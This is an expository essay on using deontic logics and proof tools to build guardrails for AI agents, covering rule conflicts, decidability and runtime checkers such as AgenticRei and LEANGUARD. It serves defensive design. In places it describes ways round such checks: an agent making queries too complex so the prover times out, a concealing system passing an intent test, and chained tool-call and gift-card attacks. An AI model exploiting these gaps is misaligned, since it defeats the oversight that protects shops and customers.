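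The company could have processed Peter's data lawfully, so it has an ideal obligation to do so. It is too late for that now, and the processing is unlawful in all the actual versions. One condition on *ob* is that an obligation survives in any narrower context where it can still be fulfilled. The duty to erase the data survives as an actual obligation if the company can still either erase the data or keep it, but not if the only copy is on a tape that nobody can reach. A guardrail that uses this logic needs input on whether the violation is beyond repair, as well as on whether it happened.

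Some philosophers doubt that a broken duty is merely ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the rule that if Doe kills his mother, he must kill her gently. It is hard to accept that Doe has no actual obligation to spare her just because he is going to kill her. Carmo and Jones's definitions avoid this problem as long as Doe can still refrain. Some actual versions then contain no killing, so his actual obligation is to spare her, and the duty to kill gently does not detach.

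### A flaw in the Carmo and Jones logic

The conditions on *ob* turn out to be too strong. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) proves that four of them together make everything that is still possible obligatory once somebody violates a duty. The 2018 Isabelle embedding includes all four. Applied to the data example, the argument runs as follows, assuming that some world combines unlawful processing with the killing of Mary:

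1. Lawful processing is obligatory. Now leave out all the worlds that combine unlawful processing with the killing. Lawful processing is still possible in the remaining worlds, so it is still obligatory there.
2. Add those worlds back. By the condition for widening a context, it is now obligatory that the company either processes the data lawfully or kills Mary.
3. Consider only the worlds with unlawful processing. This obligation can still be fulfilled there, so it still holds.
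4. In those worlds, the only way to fulfil it is to kill Mary.

Therefore, if the unlawful processing is settled and it is still open whether Mary is killed, the company has an actual obligation to kill her. It also has an actual obligation to keep Peter's data, even though it has an obligation to erase the data.

Tests can easily miss this explosion. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) ran a simpler version of the data example in both standard deontic logic and the Carmo and Jones logic. In the Carmo and Jones logic, the provers derived the duty to erase the data, and Nitpick found countermodels to a duty to keep it and to a duty to kill the boss. But they tested only unconditional obligations, and the explosion appears when the query is about what is obligatory given the violation.

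Kjos-Hanssen finds a milder fault in Carmo and Jones's 2022 revision of their system. Suppose that a student whose grade is A or B ought to get the A, and that a student whose grade is C or D ought to get the C. In both cases, the grade ought to be "A or C", since only one of those two is possible. Combining the cases, a student whose grade is anything from A to D ought to get A or C. If the A is then ruled out, "A or C" is still possible, so a student who will get a B, C or D ought to get the C, even though a B would be better.

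The strongest of Carmo and Jones's 1997 systems has a more serious problem, because its only nontrivial finite models are those in which a single world is forbidden and the sole duty is to avoid it. Kjos-Hanssen verified all of these results in Lean. They show how proof assistants can help before anybody writes a rule, since a developer relying on intuition and a few test cases could have adopted any of these logics.

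### Violations, conflicts, exceptions and gaps

Rules can seem to conflict even when no duty has been broken. Suppose a shop's agent must refund faulty items, must not pay money into a frozen account, and must report any payment that reaches one anyway.

| Situation | Example | Has the agent broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The agent has paid money into a frozen account. | Yes, and it must now report the payment. |
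| Conflict | A customer with a frozen account returns a faulty item. | Not yet, but it will whether or not it pays. |
| Exception | The same customer, but the shop's rules suspend refunds while an account is frozen. | Not if it withholds the refund. |
| Gap | A customer asks for free gift wrapping, which no rule mentions. | No, whatever it does. |

Violations and exceptions are easy to confuse because the rules for them can have the same form. Parent and van der Torre discuss a set of regulations for cottages, adapted from an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. Under these regulations, there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white, and if there is a dog, there must be a white fence. An owner with a fence and no dog has broken the first rule, and the fence should at least be white. An owner with a dog and a white fence has broken no rule, because the third rule is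 an exception to the first.

Many systems resolve conflicts between rules by letting the more specific rule win. This works for the rule about the dog. But "if there is a fence, it must be white" is also more specific than "there must be no fence", so such a system would treat every fence as an exception to the ban and never report a violation. Under Parent and van der Torre's definition, which distinguishes the two cases, a rule is contrary-to-duty if its condition is incompatible with what the other rule requires. Having a fence is incompatible with having no fence, but having a dog isn't.

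Exceptions can also be abused. Parent and van der Torre describe someone who has promised to go to a party but doesn't want to, and who leaves the coffee machine on so that she will have to rush home to prevent a disaster. The duty to prevent the disaster overrides the promise. Some logics therefore include a principle that forbids creating such a conflict. Without one, an agent could escape its duty to pay refunds by getting an account frozen.

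### Four treatments of one conflict

The agent dealing with the customer who has a frozen account and a faulty item might also be required to log every fault. In standard deontic logic, its duties to refund and not to refund form a contradiction, which makes every action obligatory, including deleting the shop's order records.

A logic can tolerate the conflict by allowing "the agent must refund" and "the agent must not refund" to be true together. This requires giving up axiom D, but that alone isn't enough. Suppose the logic combines two duties only when both can be fulfilled together, and also lets a duty imply weaker ones, so that a duty to refund implies a duty to "refund or delete the records". The agent can fulfil this weaker duty without refunding, by deleting the records. The logic therefore combines it with the duty not to refund, and it still follows that the agent must delete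 the records.

Parent and van der Torre call this van Fraassen's paradox, after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Blocking it requires restricting one of the two principles, but both are useful. For example, if the rules require the agent to refund or replace a faulty item, and also not to refund it, the agent should be able to work out that it must replace the item. A logic that avoids the paradox still leaves the guardrail with an action that is both obligatory and forbidden, so the guardrail needs a further policy, such as asking a person.

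Priorities settle the conflict by ranking the rules. If the rule about frozen accounts outranks the rule about refunds, the agent must not pay. This is simple with two rules, but a ranking can be ambiguous when obeying one rule makes another apply. Parent and van der Torre discuss an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which a priest, a bishop and a cardinal give orders in ascending order of authority. The priest says to turn on the heating, the bishop says to open the window, and the cardinal says not to open the window if the heating is on. Three reasonable methods give three answers:

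- **Greedy:** follow the highest-ranking order that currently applies, then the next. The cardinal's order doesn't apply at first, so one opens the window and turns on the heating, which violates the cardinal's order.
- **Last link:** compare only the orders that directly concern the window. The cardinal outranks the bishop, so one turns on the heating and leaves the window shut. But the cardinal's order would never have applied if one had ignored the priest, whom the bishop outranks.
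- **Weakest link:** treat a chain of orders as only as strong as its weakest member. One opens the window and leaves the heating off.

A developer who relies on priorities must therefore choose both the ranking and the method for applying it.

Defeasible deontic logic makes exceptions part of the rules. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it, and whoever writes the rules states which are stronger. If the rule about frozen accounts is stronger, it follows that the agent must not refund. If neither rule is stronger, neither conclusion follows, but the agent must still log the fault. In that case, a guardrail that blocks only what is provably forbidden would allow the refund, while one that requires a proof of permission would block it.

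*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds explicit permissions that act as exceptions to prohibitions. The logic can also express a contrary-to-duty obligation as an ordered list, such as "process the data lawfully, or failing that, erase it". Computing the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, which is useful for a guardrail that has to answer while a customer waits.

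Input/output logic represents each norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x ought to be the case", rather than as a statement that is true or false. It takes facts as input and returns obligations as output. In the basic version, the frozen account and the faulty item produce both "refund" and "do not refund", so the output is inconsistent. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) shows that Chisholm's original puzzle also produces inconsistent output in the versions where one obligation can activate another norm.

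Constrained input/output logic deals with this by discarding as few norms as it can. It finds every set of norms whose output is consistent but would become inconsistent if any other norm were added. One option is then to keep only the obligations that all these sets produce. In the shop, one set contains the refund rule and the logging rule, and the other contains the frozen-account rule and the logging rule. Under this option, only the duty to log the fault remains, because it is the only obligation both sets produce.

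The same method gives the right answer about Peter's data. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a form in which the output must also be consistent with the input, because what has happened cannot be undone. Unlawful processing is part of the input, so the method drops the lawfulness norm, and the erasure norm then produces a duty to erase. But the output no longer shows that the company did anything wrong. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) similarly objects that dropping the original duty is right for one kind of case and wrong for another, and that the logic needs a way to distinguish violations from exceptions.

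Constrained input/output logic is also hard to check with proof assistants. It has no known proof theory, meaning no known set of inference rules for deriving its conclusions step by step. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* instead translates the problem into whether certain propositional formulas can be true, which fast solvers can answer. To certify a result, a kernel would have to check that the solver had considered every maximal consistent set and that none of these sets could be enlarged without becoming inconsistent.

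### Ranked rules in AgenticRei

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype policy engine for AI agents that uses priorities together with explicit waivers. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call or message from an agent and reduces it to the actor, the action and its target. It then looks up the applicable rules in a database that can also reason about categories, so a ban on reading health information covers genetic test results without naming them. It does not run a theorem prover or produce proofs.

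Its rules can be permissions, prohibitions, obligations or dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Authors rank particular pairs of rules with a separate statement, known as a meta-policy. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes payments for a bank:

- The agent must not make high-value payments.
- It may make a payment that the treasury has approved. A meta-policy ranks this permission above the prohibition.
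- When it makes such a payment, it must file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days.
- It need not file the report if the recipient belongs to an exempt category. A second meta-policy ranks this dispensation above the duty to file.

Raising an agent's spending limit then requires a change to the written policy, which leaves a record. Other engines are less flexible. In the policy language Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, according to Joshi and colleagues. That is a safe default for a guardrail, but Cedar could not express the treasury's power to approve a payment the general rule forbids.

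AgenticRei denies an action if no rule permits it or if an error or timeout occurs. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The system reliably issues obligations, but it can only track whether the agent fulfils them and raise an alarm if a deadline passes. The prototype simulates the check on the treasury's credentials.

The example shows how a formal rule can differ from its intended meaning. Joshi and colleagues describe the report as mandatory for payments above a regulatory threshold. In their code, the duty to file applies to every payment that the treasury approves, and no rule includes the threshold. The engine would therefore enforce the duty even for approved payments below the threshold.

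### Where the ranking comes from

None of these methods can determine whether refunds matter more than frozen accounts. Parent and van der Torre state that resolving a conflict between two obligations requires additional information. This might be the authority of whoever issued the rules, the dates of the rules, or how specific they are, but these can disagree, as when a recent and specific company policy clashes with an older and more general law. Somebody then has to make a legal or moral judgement about which consideration prevails. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, who introduced input/output logic, accept this limit. According to *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017), they think logic should serve a set of norms as its "secretarial assistant" and not determine what the norms are.

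A defender of formal checking can reply that a prover is still useful if it reveals a conflict before the agent meets it, even without resolving it. In the shop example, a developer could use a model finder to check whether the refund rule and the frozen-account rule, which nobody has ranked, can both apply at once. It would find the case of a customer with a frozen account and a faulty item, and the shop's managers could then decide which rule should take priority. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) similarly uses the theorem prover Hyper to check whether a set of norms is consistent and whether any norm already follows from the others. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy language lacks this kind of advance check.

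I think this reply is largely right, but the check is only as good as the situations it covers.

Checking rules two at a time misses some conflicts. An agent can obey any two of "refund or replace faulty items", "do not refund" and "do not replace", but not all three. The search for conflicts also has to include situations in which somebody has already broken a rule, because the conflict between the data-protection norms appears only then. A model finder given too few facts about the shop will report conflicts that could never arise, such as one involving the frozen account of a customer who paid in cash and has no account.

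The agent will still encounter some conflicts while running. Blocking the action is the usual cautious response, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. If the guardrail stops the refund, the shop's own rules still require it to pay the customer with the faulty item.

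## Time, knowledge and agency, and the limits of decidability

An operator that means only "it is obligatory that" cannot express deadlines, what an agent knows, or what it can bring about on its own. The shop's duty to pay the customer who has the faulty item probably has a deadline. Nobody can expect the agent to act on the duty before it knows the item is faulty. The agent can send the payment, but the customer's bank has to accept it.

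Laws also contain norms that depend on time, belief and agency. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies such norms in the act. For instance, importers must check a high-risk AI system before putting it on the market, and providers must take corrective action once they have reason to think a system breaks the rules.

Extra operators let developers state such rules more accurately. But they bring new paradoxes, and some combinations lead to questions that no program can always answer, which matters for a guardrail because it has to answer before every action.

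### Deadlines and the order of events

Temporal logic uses moments as its worlds. In linear temporal logic, the moments are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes how John Harrison embedded this logic in the proof assistant HOL Light, with each moment related to itself and every later one. A proposition becomes a function from moments to truth values, and the operators get definitions much like the one for obligation:

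| Operator | Definition | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| G p | λn. ∀m. n ≤ m → p m | p is true now and always will be |
| F p | λn. ∃m. n ≤ m ∧ p m | p is true now or will be at some point |
| Once p | λn. ∃m. m ≤ n ∧ p m | p is true now or was at some point |

The rule that the agent must not charge a card before the customer has confirmed requires G(charge → Once confirm) to be true.

The duty to refund needs a deadline, because otherwise nobody could ever show that the agent had broken it. The formula O F refund sets no deadline, so the agent could always refund the customer tomorrow. If moments are days, "refund within 14 days" abbreviates a finite list of alternatives (refund today, or tomorrow, and so on), and at the end of the last day anyone can see whether the agent has complied.

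The order of the operators also matters. "It is obligatory that the agent issues a refund within 14 days" gives the agent a duty today. "Within 14 days, it will be obligatory that the agent issues a refund" can be true even if the agent has no duty until the last day. In a simple combination of standard deontic logic and linear temporal logic, unfulfilled duties don't automatically persist. If on Monday the agent must issue a refund within 14 days and it does nothing that day, it doesn't follow that on Tuesday it must do so within 13 days, because the ideal worlds on Tuesday may be different. The developer has to add a principle that carries unfulfilled duties forward, and must also decide whether a duty ends when its deadline passes, like a duty to attend a meeting, or continues, like a debt.

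### What the agent knows

Epistemic logic also uses possible worlds. "The agent knows that p", written K p, is true if p holds in every world the agent cannot rule out. The actual world is always one of these, so whatever the agent knows is true. Belief is defined in the same way but without that requirement, so beliefs can be false.

The rule "charge only if the customer has confirmed" differs from "charge only if you know that the customer has confirmed". If the customer has confirmed but the message is stuck in a queue, an agent that charges the card obeys the first rule by luck and breaks the second.

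To apply the second rule, a guardrail needs a test for knowledge, such as whether a trusted log contains the confirmation. This test can differ a lot from the formal operator K, under which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If ten thousand transactions together imply that a customer is committing fraud, an agent that knows the transactions also "knows" about the fraud, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. A rule to report all known fraud would then be impossible to follow in practice.

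Combining knowledge with obligation creates a paradox that Lennart Åqvist, who also developed system E, described in 1967. Suppose an order is fraudulent and the shop's security agent ought to know it, so O K fraud. Knowing something implies that it is true, so K fraud → fraud is a logical truth. In standard deontic logic every logical truth is obligatory, so O(K fraud → fraud) also holds. By axiom K, these two obligations imply O fraud, which means that the order ought to be fraudulent.

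System E avoids the worst of this if the developer writes the duty conditionally, as "given that the order is fraudulent, the agent ought to know that it is." The same reasoning then yields only that, given fraud, there ought to be fraud. System E already accepts that any condition ought to hold given itself, and no unconditional duty follows from this.

### Who brings something about

STIT logic adds an operator for "agent i sees to it that p", written [i]p. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, explain it with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who are riding towards each other. Each can keep to the left or to the right, which gives four worlds:

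| World | Jade | Kai | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | left | left | no |
| w2 | right | left | yes |
| w3 | left | right | yes |
| w4 | right | right | no |

A choice is a set of worlds. By keeping left, Jade limits the outcome to w1 or w3, and Kai determines which comes about. [Jade]p is true in a world if p holds in every world compatible with the choice Jade makes there. In w1, Jade sees to it that she is on the left. She doesn't see to it that they avoid a collision, because her choice is also compatible with w3, where they collide.

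Each agent i has a set of ideal worlds, and "i ought to see to it that p" is true if p holds in all of them. British traffic law makes w1 and w3 ideal for Jade, and w1 and w2 ideal for Kai. If both do their duty, they end up in w1 and don't collide, although neither could have ensured this alone.

In this logic, each agent has at least one ideal world, and if a world is ideal for an agent, so is every other world compatible with the same choice. Agents can therefore always do what they ought to do. If Jade ought to see to it that p, then p holds in all her ideal worlds. At least one of her choices is compatible only with ideal worlds, so she can see to it that p by making that choice.

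So if developers write that the shop's agent ought to see to it that the customer receives the money, and add that none of the agent's choices would guarantee this, the formulas contradict each other. They should instead write that the agent ought to send the payment.

The simple operator also has the odd result that every agent "sees to it" that p if p is true whatever anyone does. For example, Jade sees to it that today is Tuesday. The "deliberative" version of STIT also requires that p could have been false, which brings it closer to what people mean when they hold someone responsible.

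### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Machine ethics often needs all of these notions at once. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a language called the deontic cognitive event calculus to formalise a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Its core is the event calculus, a theory of how events start and end states of affairs. For example, a customer's message starts the state "order confirmed", and a change of price ends it. To this, the language adds quantifiers and operators that name an agent and a time:

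- K(a, t, p): agent a knows at time t that p. Similar operators express belief (B), desire (D) and intention (I).
- O(a, t, p, q): if p, then a ought at time t to see to q.

Operators can contain one another, so a developer can write that the agent knows at noon that the customer believed at eleven that the exchange was free. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use inference rules to give the operators their meaning and reject possible worlds as an account of it.

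Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, present a small part of the calculus with belief, obligation and goals. Besides ordinary first-order inference, it has two rules:

- **Belief:** an agent draws conclusions from its beliefs, and beliefs persist. If it believes "p or q" at one time and "not p" at another, it believes q from the later time on.
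- **Obligation:** if an agent believes that p, and believes that it ought to see to q if p, then q becomes its goal.

The second rule is factual detachment applied to what the agent believes, so an agent with a false belief about its duties can derive a wrong goal by a valid proof. Beliefs also persist. If the agent believes "the card is valid" at nine and "the card is not valid" at ten, it has contradictory beliefs from ten onwards. To avoid this, the developer has to include the time in the belief itself, as in "the card is valid at nine".

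### How ShadowProver searches

Good provers exist for first-order logic, and there are two obvious ways to use them for such a calculus. One is to treat "believes" as an ordinary predicate, which is fast but leads to contradictions. Suppose the agent believes that the holder of a certain card has confirmed, and the holder is in fact Dana, a thief the agent has never heard of. Ordinary logic lets the prover replace "the holder of the card" with "Dana" and conclude that the agent believes Dana has confirmed. If the premises also state that the agent has no beliefs about Dana, this conclusion contradicts them. The other way is to write out all the rules of the calculus in first-order logic, which is accurate but, according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, "excruciatingly slow".

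Their prover, ShadowProver, alternates between a first-order prover and the modal rules. Suppose the agent believes that an item is faulty, and believes that it ought to give a refund if the item is faulty. A third premise is that if it has the goal of giving a refund, it opens a ticket. ShadowProver could prove that the agent opens a ticket as follows:

1. Replace each formula that starts with a modal operator by a new letter, its "shadow". The premises become A, B, and "if C, then ticket".
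2. Ask the first-order prover for a proof of "ticket". It fails, because nothing implies C.
3. Return to the original premises and apply the modal rules. The obligation rule adds the goal of giving a refund.
4. Replace modal formulas by letters again. The new premise is C, and the first-order prover finds the proof.

The first-order prover treats each belief as a single unit, so it can't replace "the cardholder" with "Dana" inside one. ShadowProver reports failure if a round of modal rules adds nothing new.

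A reported failure is weak evidence that no proof exists. The algorithm in the 2019 paper assumes a first-order prover that reports failure whenever there is no proof. No program can do this in every case, so in practice the prover needs a time limit and may stop before finding a proof that exists. The paper also leaves for future work the proofs that the algorithm is sound (it derives only what the rules allow) and complete (it finds every proof there is).

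### Which questions a program can always settle

A logic is decidable if some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no on whether a formula is valid. In the table, "semi-decidable" means that some procedure eventually confirms every valid formula, but no procedure can also correctly reject every invalid one. Any logic with a complete proof system has a procedure that confirms every valid formula, because a program can list all possible proofs until it reaches a proof of that formula.

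| Logic | What it can express | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | obligation | decidable |
| Linear temporal logic; epistemic logic | order of events; knowledge | decidable |
| System E | conditional obligation | decidable |
| Deontic STIT at a single moment | choices and duties of several agents | decidable |
| STIT with time | choices and their later effects | complete proof systems exist; decidability open for various deontic versions |
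| First-order deontic logic | duties about "every order" or "some card" | semi-decidable |
| Belief, obligation and goals in the small event-calculus fragment | the same, with beliefs and times | semi-decidable |
| Higher-order logic with Henkin models | properties and functions as well | semi-decidable |
| Higher-order logic with standard models | properties and functions, with every possible one included | neither |
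| First-order linear temporal logic | "every order will at some point…" | neither |

The first four rows concern propositional versions, without "every" and "some". Adding these quantifiers brings in all of first-order logic, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. The last two logics can describe the arithmetic of the natural numbers so exactly that no proof system captures all their valid formulas. Even a simple-looking rule, such as "every order will eventually receive an answer", belongs in the last row if a developer writes it with unrestricted quantifiers over orders and times.

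Even in a decidable logic, determining whether a formula is valid can take a long time. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gives a decision procedure for system E and proves that every invalid formula has a countermodel of polynomial size, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. A program can check such a countermodel quickly, although finding it may take much longer.

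Deciding whether a STIT formula can be true gets considerably harder with a second agent. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) shows that the problem is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. NEXPTIME contains the problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it could guess correctly at each step. The hardest of them, including this one, provably have no polynomial-time solution. It also follows that with two agents, no polynomial in a formula's length bounds the size of the smallest model that makes it true, because otherwise the problem would be in NP. These results concern STIT without obligations, but adding obligations can't make the problem easier. The results also describe worst cases, and a shop's actual rules may be far simpler.

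### Proof, countermodel or no answer

A guardrail can ask a prover and a model finder whether the rules permit a charge, or whether they forbid it. Each question has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | "Do the rules permit it?" | "Do the rules forbid it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes. | Yes. |
| Countermodel | Permission doesn't follow from the rules and facts. | A prohibition doesn't follow from the rules and facts. |
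| No answer in time | Unknown. | Unknown. |

A guardrail that allows the charge whenever it finds no proof of a prohibition treats the last two rows as the same. It might then allow a charge on a busy afternoon, when the prover has less computing power, and block the same charge at night. An agent that can influence the query could also make it so complicated that the prover runs out of time.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord build this kind of test into their definition of an acceptable action. Their first condition is that the action is not forbidden, which they express formally as a certain formula having no proof. In a semi-decidable logic, no program can always confirm that a formula has no proof.

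The printed formula also seems to contain a slip. It requires that there be no proof of "it is *not* obligatory to refrain from the action", but according to the wording, it should require that there be no proof of "it is obligatory to refrain". As printed, the formula accepts a provably forbidden action, as long as the premises are consistent, and rejects one that is provably not forbidden.

Another of their conditions is that the agent doesn't intend any bad effect, again meaning that there is no proof that it does. They suggest applying such tests to existing AI systems, including neural networks, that expose a few parameters. But a system that reveals nothing about its bad intentions would meet this condition automatically.

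Even a countermodel doesn't establish permission. Lyon and van Berkel discuss Yara, who has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon and wonders whether she may drive there. Their compliance check tests whether the stated promise and facts imply a duty not to take the car. They don't, so it counts driving as compliant. But the facts don't include how long the drive takes. If one adds that Yara would be late by car, a duty not to take it follows.

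A proof of permission in classical logic is sturdier, because new facts never invalidate it, though they can make the premises contradictory.

### When every model is infinite

Model finders provide the countermodels, but the usual ones look only for finite models. Lawniczak (2025) encountered this limit in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, which embeds a STIT logic with time and obligation in Isabelle/HOL as part of a project to formalise the EU's AI Act. Sledgehammer proved all but five of the logic's axioms and rules. Nitpick timed out on the other five without finding a counterexample, and it couldn't find a model of the embedding as a whole.

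Lawniczak traced the problem to three conditions on the future:

- Every world has a later world.
- If one world is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third.
- Worlds that are alternatives at the same moment are never later than each other. Each world counts as an alternative to itself, so no world is later than itself.

Lawniczak's experiments strongly suggested that these conditions allow only infinite models, and a short argument confirms it. If there were finitely many worlds, repeatedly moving to a later world would eventually lead back to one already visited. By the second condition, that world would be later than itself, which the third condition forbids. *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) includes the third condition so that the future excludes the present. Lawniczak reports that Meder (2018),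 in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, had met a similar problem with a related logic by Lorini.

When Lawniczak relaxed the third condition to allow a world to be later than itself, Nitpick immediately found a model with a single world. But it also found counterexamples to four of the five unproved axioms and rules. One of the four expresses the independence of agents, the principle that any combination of the agents' available choices is possible. I find this counterexample suspicious because the principle concerns choices at a single moment and should hold whatever the future looks like. Its failure may point to a separate mistake in the Isabelle file. If so, the mistake went unnoticed under the original condition because that condition required infinite models, and Nitpick could not produce a counterexample.

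A guardrail built on this logic could never produce the second of the three outcomes, a countermodel. Whenever permission didn't follow from the rules, the model finder, Nitpick, would time out without showing the developer a situation that explains why. Nitpick also couldn't confirm that the rules are consistent. An expert could instead describe an infinite model by hand, perhaps with the natural numbers as its worlds, and prove in Isabelle that it satisfies the conditions, but this would have to be done before the agent is running.

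Lawniczak switched to the Carmo and Jones logic and added a much simpler STIT operator, whose only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. Nitpick can find models for this version. However, this logic loses the independence of agents and keeps the conditions on obligation that Kjos-Hanssen showed to be too strong.

### From experiments to a guardrail

Benzmüller and colleagues argue that the undecidability of higher-order logic often doesn't get in the way of experiments. They point out that a shallow embedding turns easy problems into easy problems. For example, the statement that "p and q" is obligatory everywhere becomes

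∀w. ∀v. ¬R w v ∨ (p v ∧ q v).

Here the inner quantifier matters only for worlds v related to w. Formulas restricted in this way belong to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic, and Isabelle can pass them to solvers that handle them well. The case studies support this claim.

But in the same article, Benzmüller and colleagues doubt that developers can often simplify laws and norms enough to write them without quantifiers. Their data-protection example quantifies over people and data. The argument from decidable fragments therefore applies least well to the rules they consider most realistic.

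A researcher who gets no answer in an experiment can wait, add an intermediate step, reword the formula or finish the proof by hand, as Parent and Benzmüller did for the mere addition paradox. A guardrail on a running agent has a fixed time limit and no human help, and it has to handle whatever query the agent's action produces. The experiments show that many questions of interest to researchers get an answer, but not how often a guardrail would get none. I know of no reason to expect the unanswered cases to be harmless.

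The alternative is to use a less expressive logic with a procedure that always terminates. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello could verify proofs in a deontic STIT logic, but Lyon and van Berkel note that they did not specify a proof search guaranteed to terminate. Lyon and van Berkel supply one for deontic STIT at a single moment. Their procedure in effect attempts to describe a world where the formula is false, adding worlds and facts as the rules require. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, the attempts together form a proof, but if one finishes without a contradiction, it describes a finite countermodel.

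This search can go on forever without a safeguard. Lyon and van Berkel give the example "agent 1 can see to it that p, or agent 2 can see to it that q", where each agent has at most two choices. A naive search keeps adding worlds that repeat the same pattern. Their procedure detects when a new world repeats the information in one of its ancestors and reuses the ancestor instead. They prove that this procedure always stops with the correct answer.

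Either result is a certificate that someone else can check. Suppose Yara asks whether she has a duty to walk to Kai's house, given that walking would get her there before noon. The procedure returns a countermodel containing an ideal world where she arrives on time without walking. If walking is the only way to arrive on time, the procedure returns a proof that she must walk. If she has also promised to collect a package and can't do both, it proves that her duties and the facts are inconsistent. A developer could run such checks before deployment.

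The logic offers this certainty but has no quantifiers, time, knowledge or conditional obligations, so it can't express most of the rules about broken duties. Lyon and van Berkel left writing and testing a prover to future work, and they concede that such methods "might not be optimal for real-time reasoning". The procedure by Ciabattoni and colleagues handles the conditional obligations of system E but not agents' choices. Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics*, give procedures for a family of logics that drop some of the principles of standard deontic logic, and they also extract countermodels from failed searches. Even a procedure that always stops may take longer than a customer will wait, so the guardrail needs a time limit.

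Developers can often avoid the problem by limiting the rules to a finite set of things. A customer has a handful of cards and orders, so a rule about "every card on the account" can become one statement for each card, and a deadline can become a finite list of days. This removes the quantifiers and makes the result decidable. However, the number of statements grows quickly with the number of things a rule mentions. A rule about pairs of orders, applied to a database of a thousand orders, becomes a million statements.

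If the guardrail has a complete description of the situation, it may not need to search for a proof. It can evaluate the rule directly, as one checks a formula against the table of cyclists. Lyon and van Berkel mention a program by Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas that takes a model of a deontic STIT logic with time and determines whether a given obligation holds in it. This is usually much easier than determining whether the obligation holds in every model that fits the rules. But the answer is reliable only if the model leaves nothing out. If nobody has recorded whether the customer's account is frozen, the guardrail must either guess or go back to reasoning about both possibilities.

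## Checking actions at run time: design, protection and delay

A guardrail on a running agent has to decide about every action, often while somebody waits. The delay depends largely on who does the proving and when, and there are three main designs:

- **Proof search at each call.** An automated prover tries to derive that the rules permit the action, as in Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal for robots. The rules can be as expressive as the logic, but the search may not finish in time.
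- **Proofs supplied by the agent.** The agent sends a proof with each proposed action, and a kernel checks it. The agent bears the cost of the search and can't act until it has found a proof.
- **A checker verified in advance.** Developers prove before deployment that a program evaluates the rules correctly, as with LEANGUARD, the guardrail in the online shop example. Each decision then takes one run of the program, but the rules must be simple enough for a program to evaluate directly.

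### How LEANGUARD decides

Sankar and colleagues take evidence only from trusted sources such as the shop's database, never from what the agent writes. A customer's confirmation is a separate record, tied to the exact action, its arguments, the state of the database and the details the customer saw, and it can be used only once. If a customer confirms an exchange that costs 20 euros, the agent can't use that confirmation to make one that costs 40, or to make the same exchange twice.

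LEANGUARD also logs each allowed call before the tool runs. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the log entry prevents the agent from repeating it.

The log matters because a series of harmless calls can add up to a harmful one. An agent may read a customer's file and may send emails, but it should not read the file and then email it to a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind in the STAC benchmark succeed more than 90% of the time. Rules that look at one call in isolation miss them, so LEANGUARD has three operators for the past:

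- **PREVIOUS p:** p held at the last relevant event.
- **ONCE p:** p held at some earlier event.
- **p SINCE q:** p has held continuously since an event at which q held. An example is "the price has stayed the same since the customer confirmed".

A rule can limit each operator to a time period, such as the last ten minutes, or to events involving the same customer, conversation or order.

There are three kinds of rule. A permit makes a call eligible, a requirement states a condition that the call must meet, and a forbid blocks it. Write *c* for the proposed call together with the facts and the log, and P, R and F for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. The decision is then

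allow(c) ⟺ (∃p ∈ P. p(c)) ∧ (∀r ∈ R. r(c)) ∧ (∀f ∈ F. ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

LEANGUARD allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and it has evaluated all of them without an error. For example, suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and the database has no date for a certain order. LEANGUARD is fail-closed, so it counts the missing date as an error and denies the call. If it treated the missing date as "not more than 90 days old", the rule would not block the refund.

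The table applies the main conditions to the gift card attack in the shop. The first call bills the attacker's card. The agent makes the second call with a valid payment method after the customer has confirmed.

| Condition | Evidence | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use this tool (permit) | policy | holds | holds |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | database, log | holds | holds |
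| The agent has read the order's status (ONCE) | log | holds | holds |
| The order has arrived | database | holds | holds |
| Nobody has exchanged this order before | log | holds | holds |
| The gift card or other payment method is on the account | database | fails | holds |
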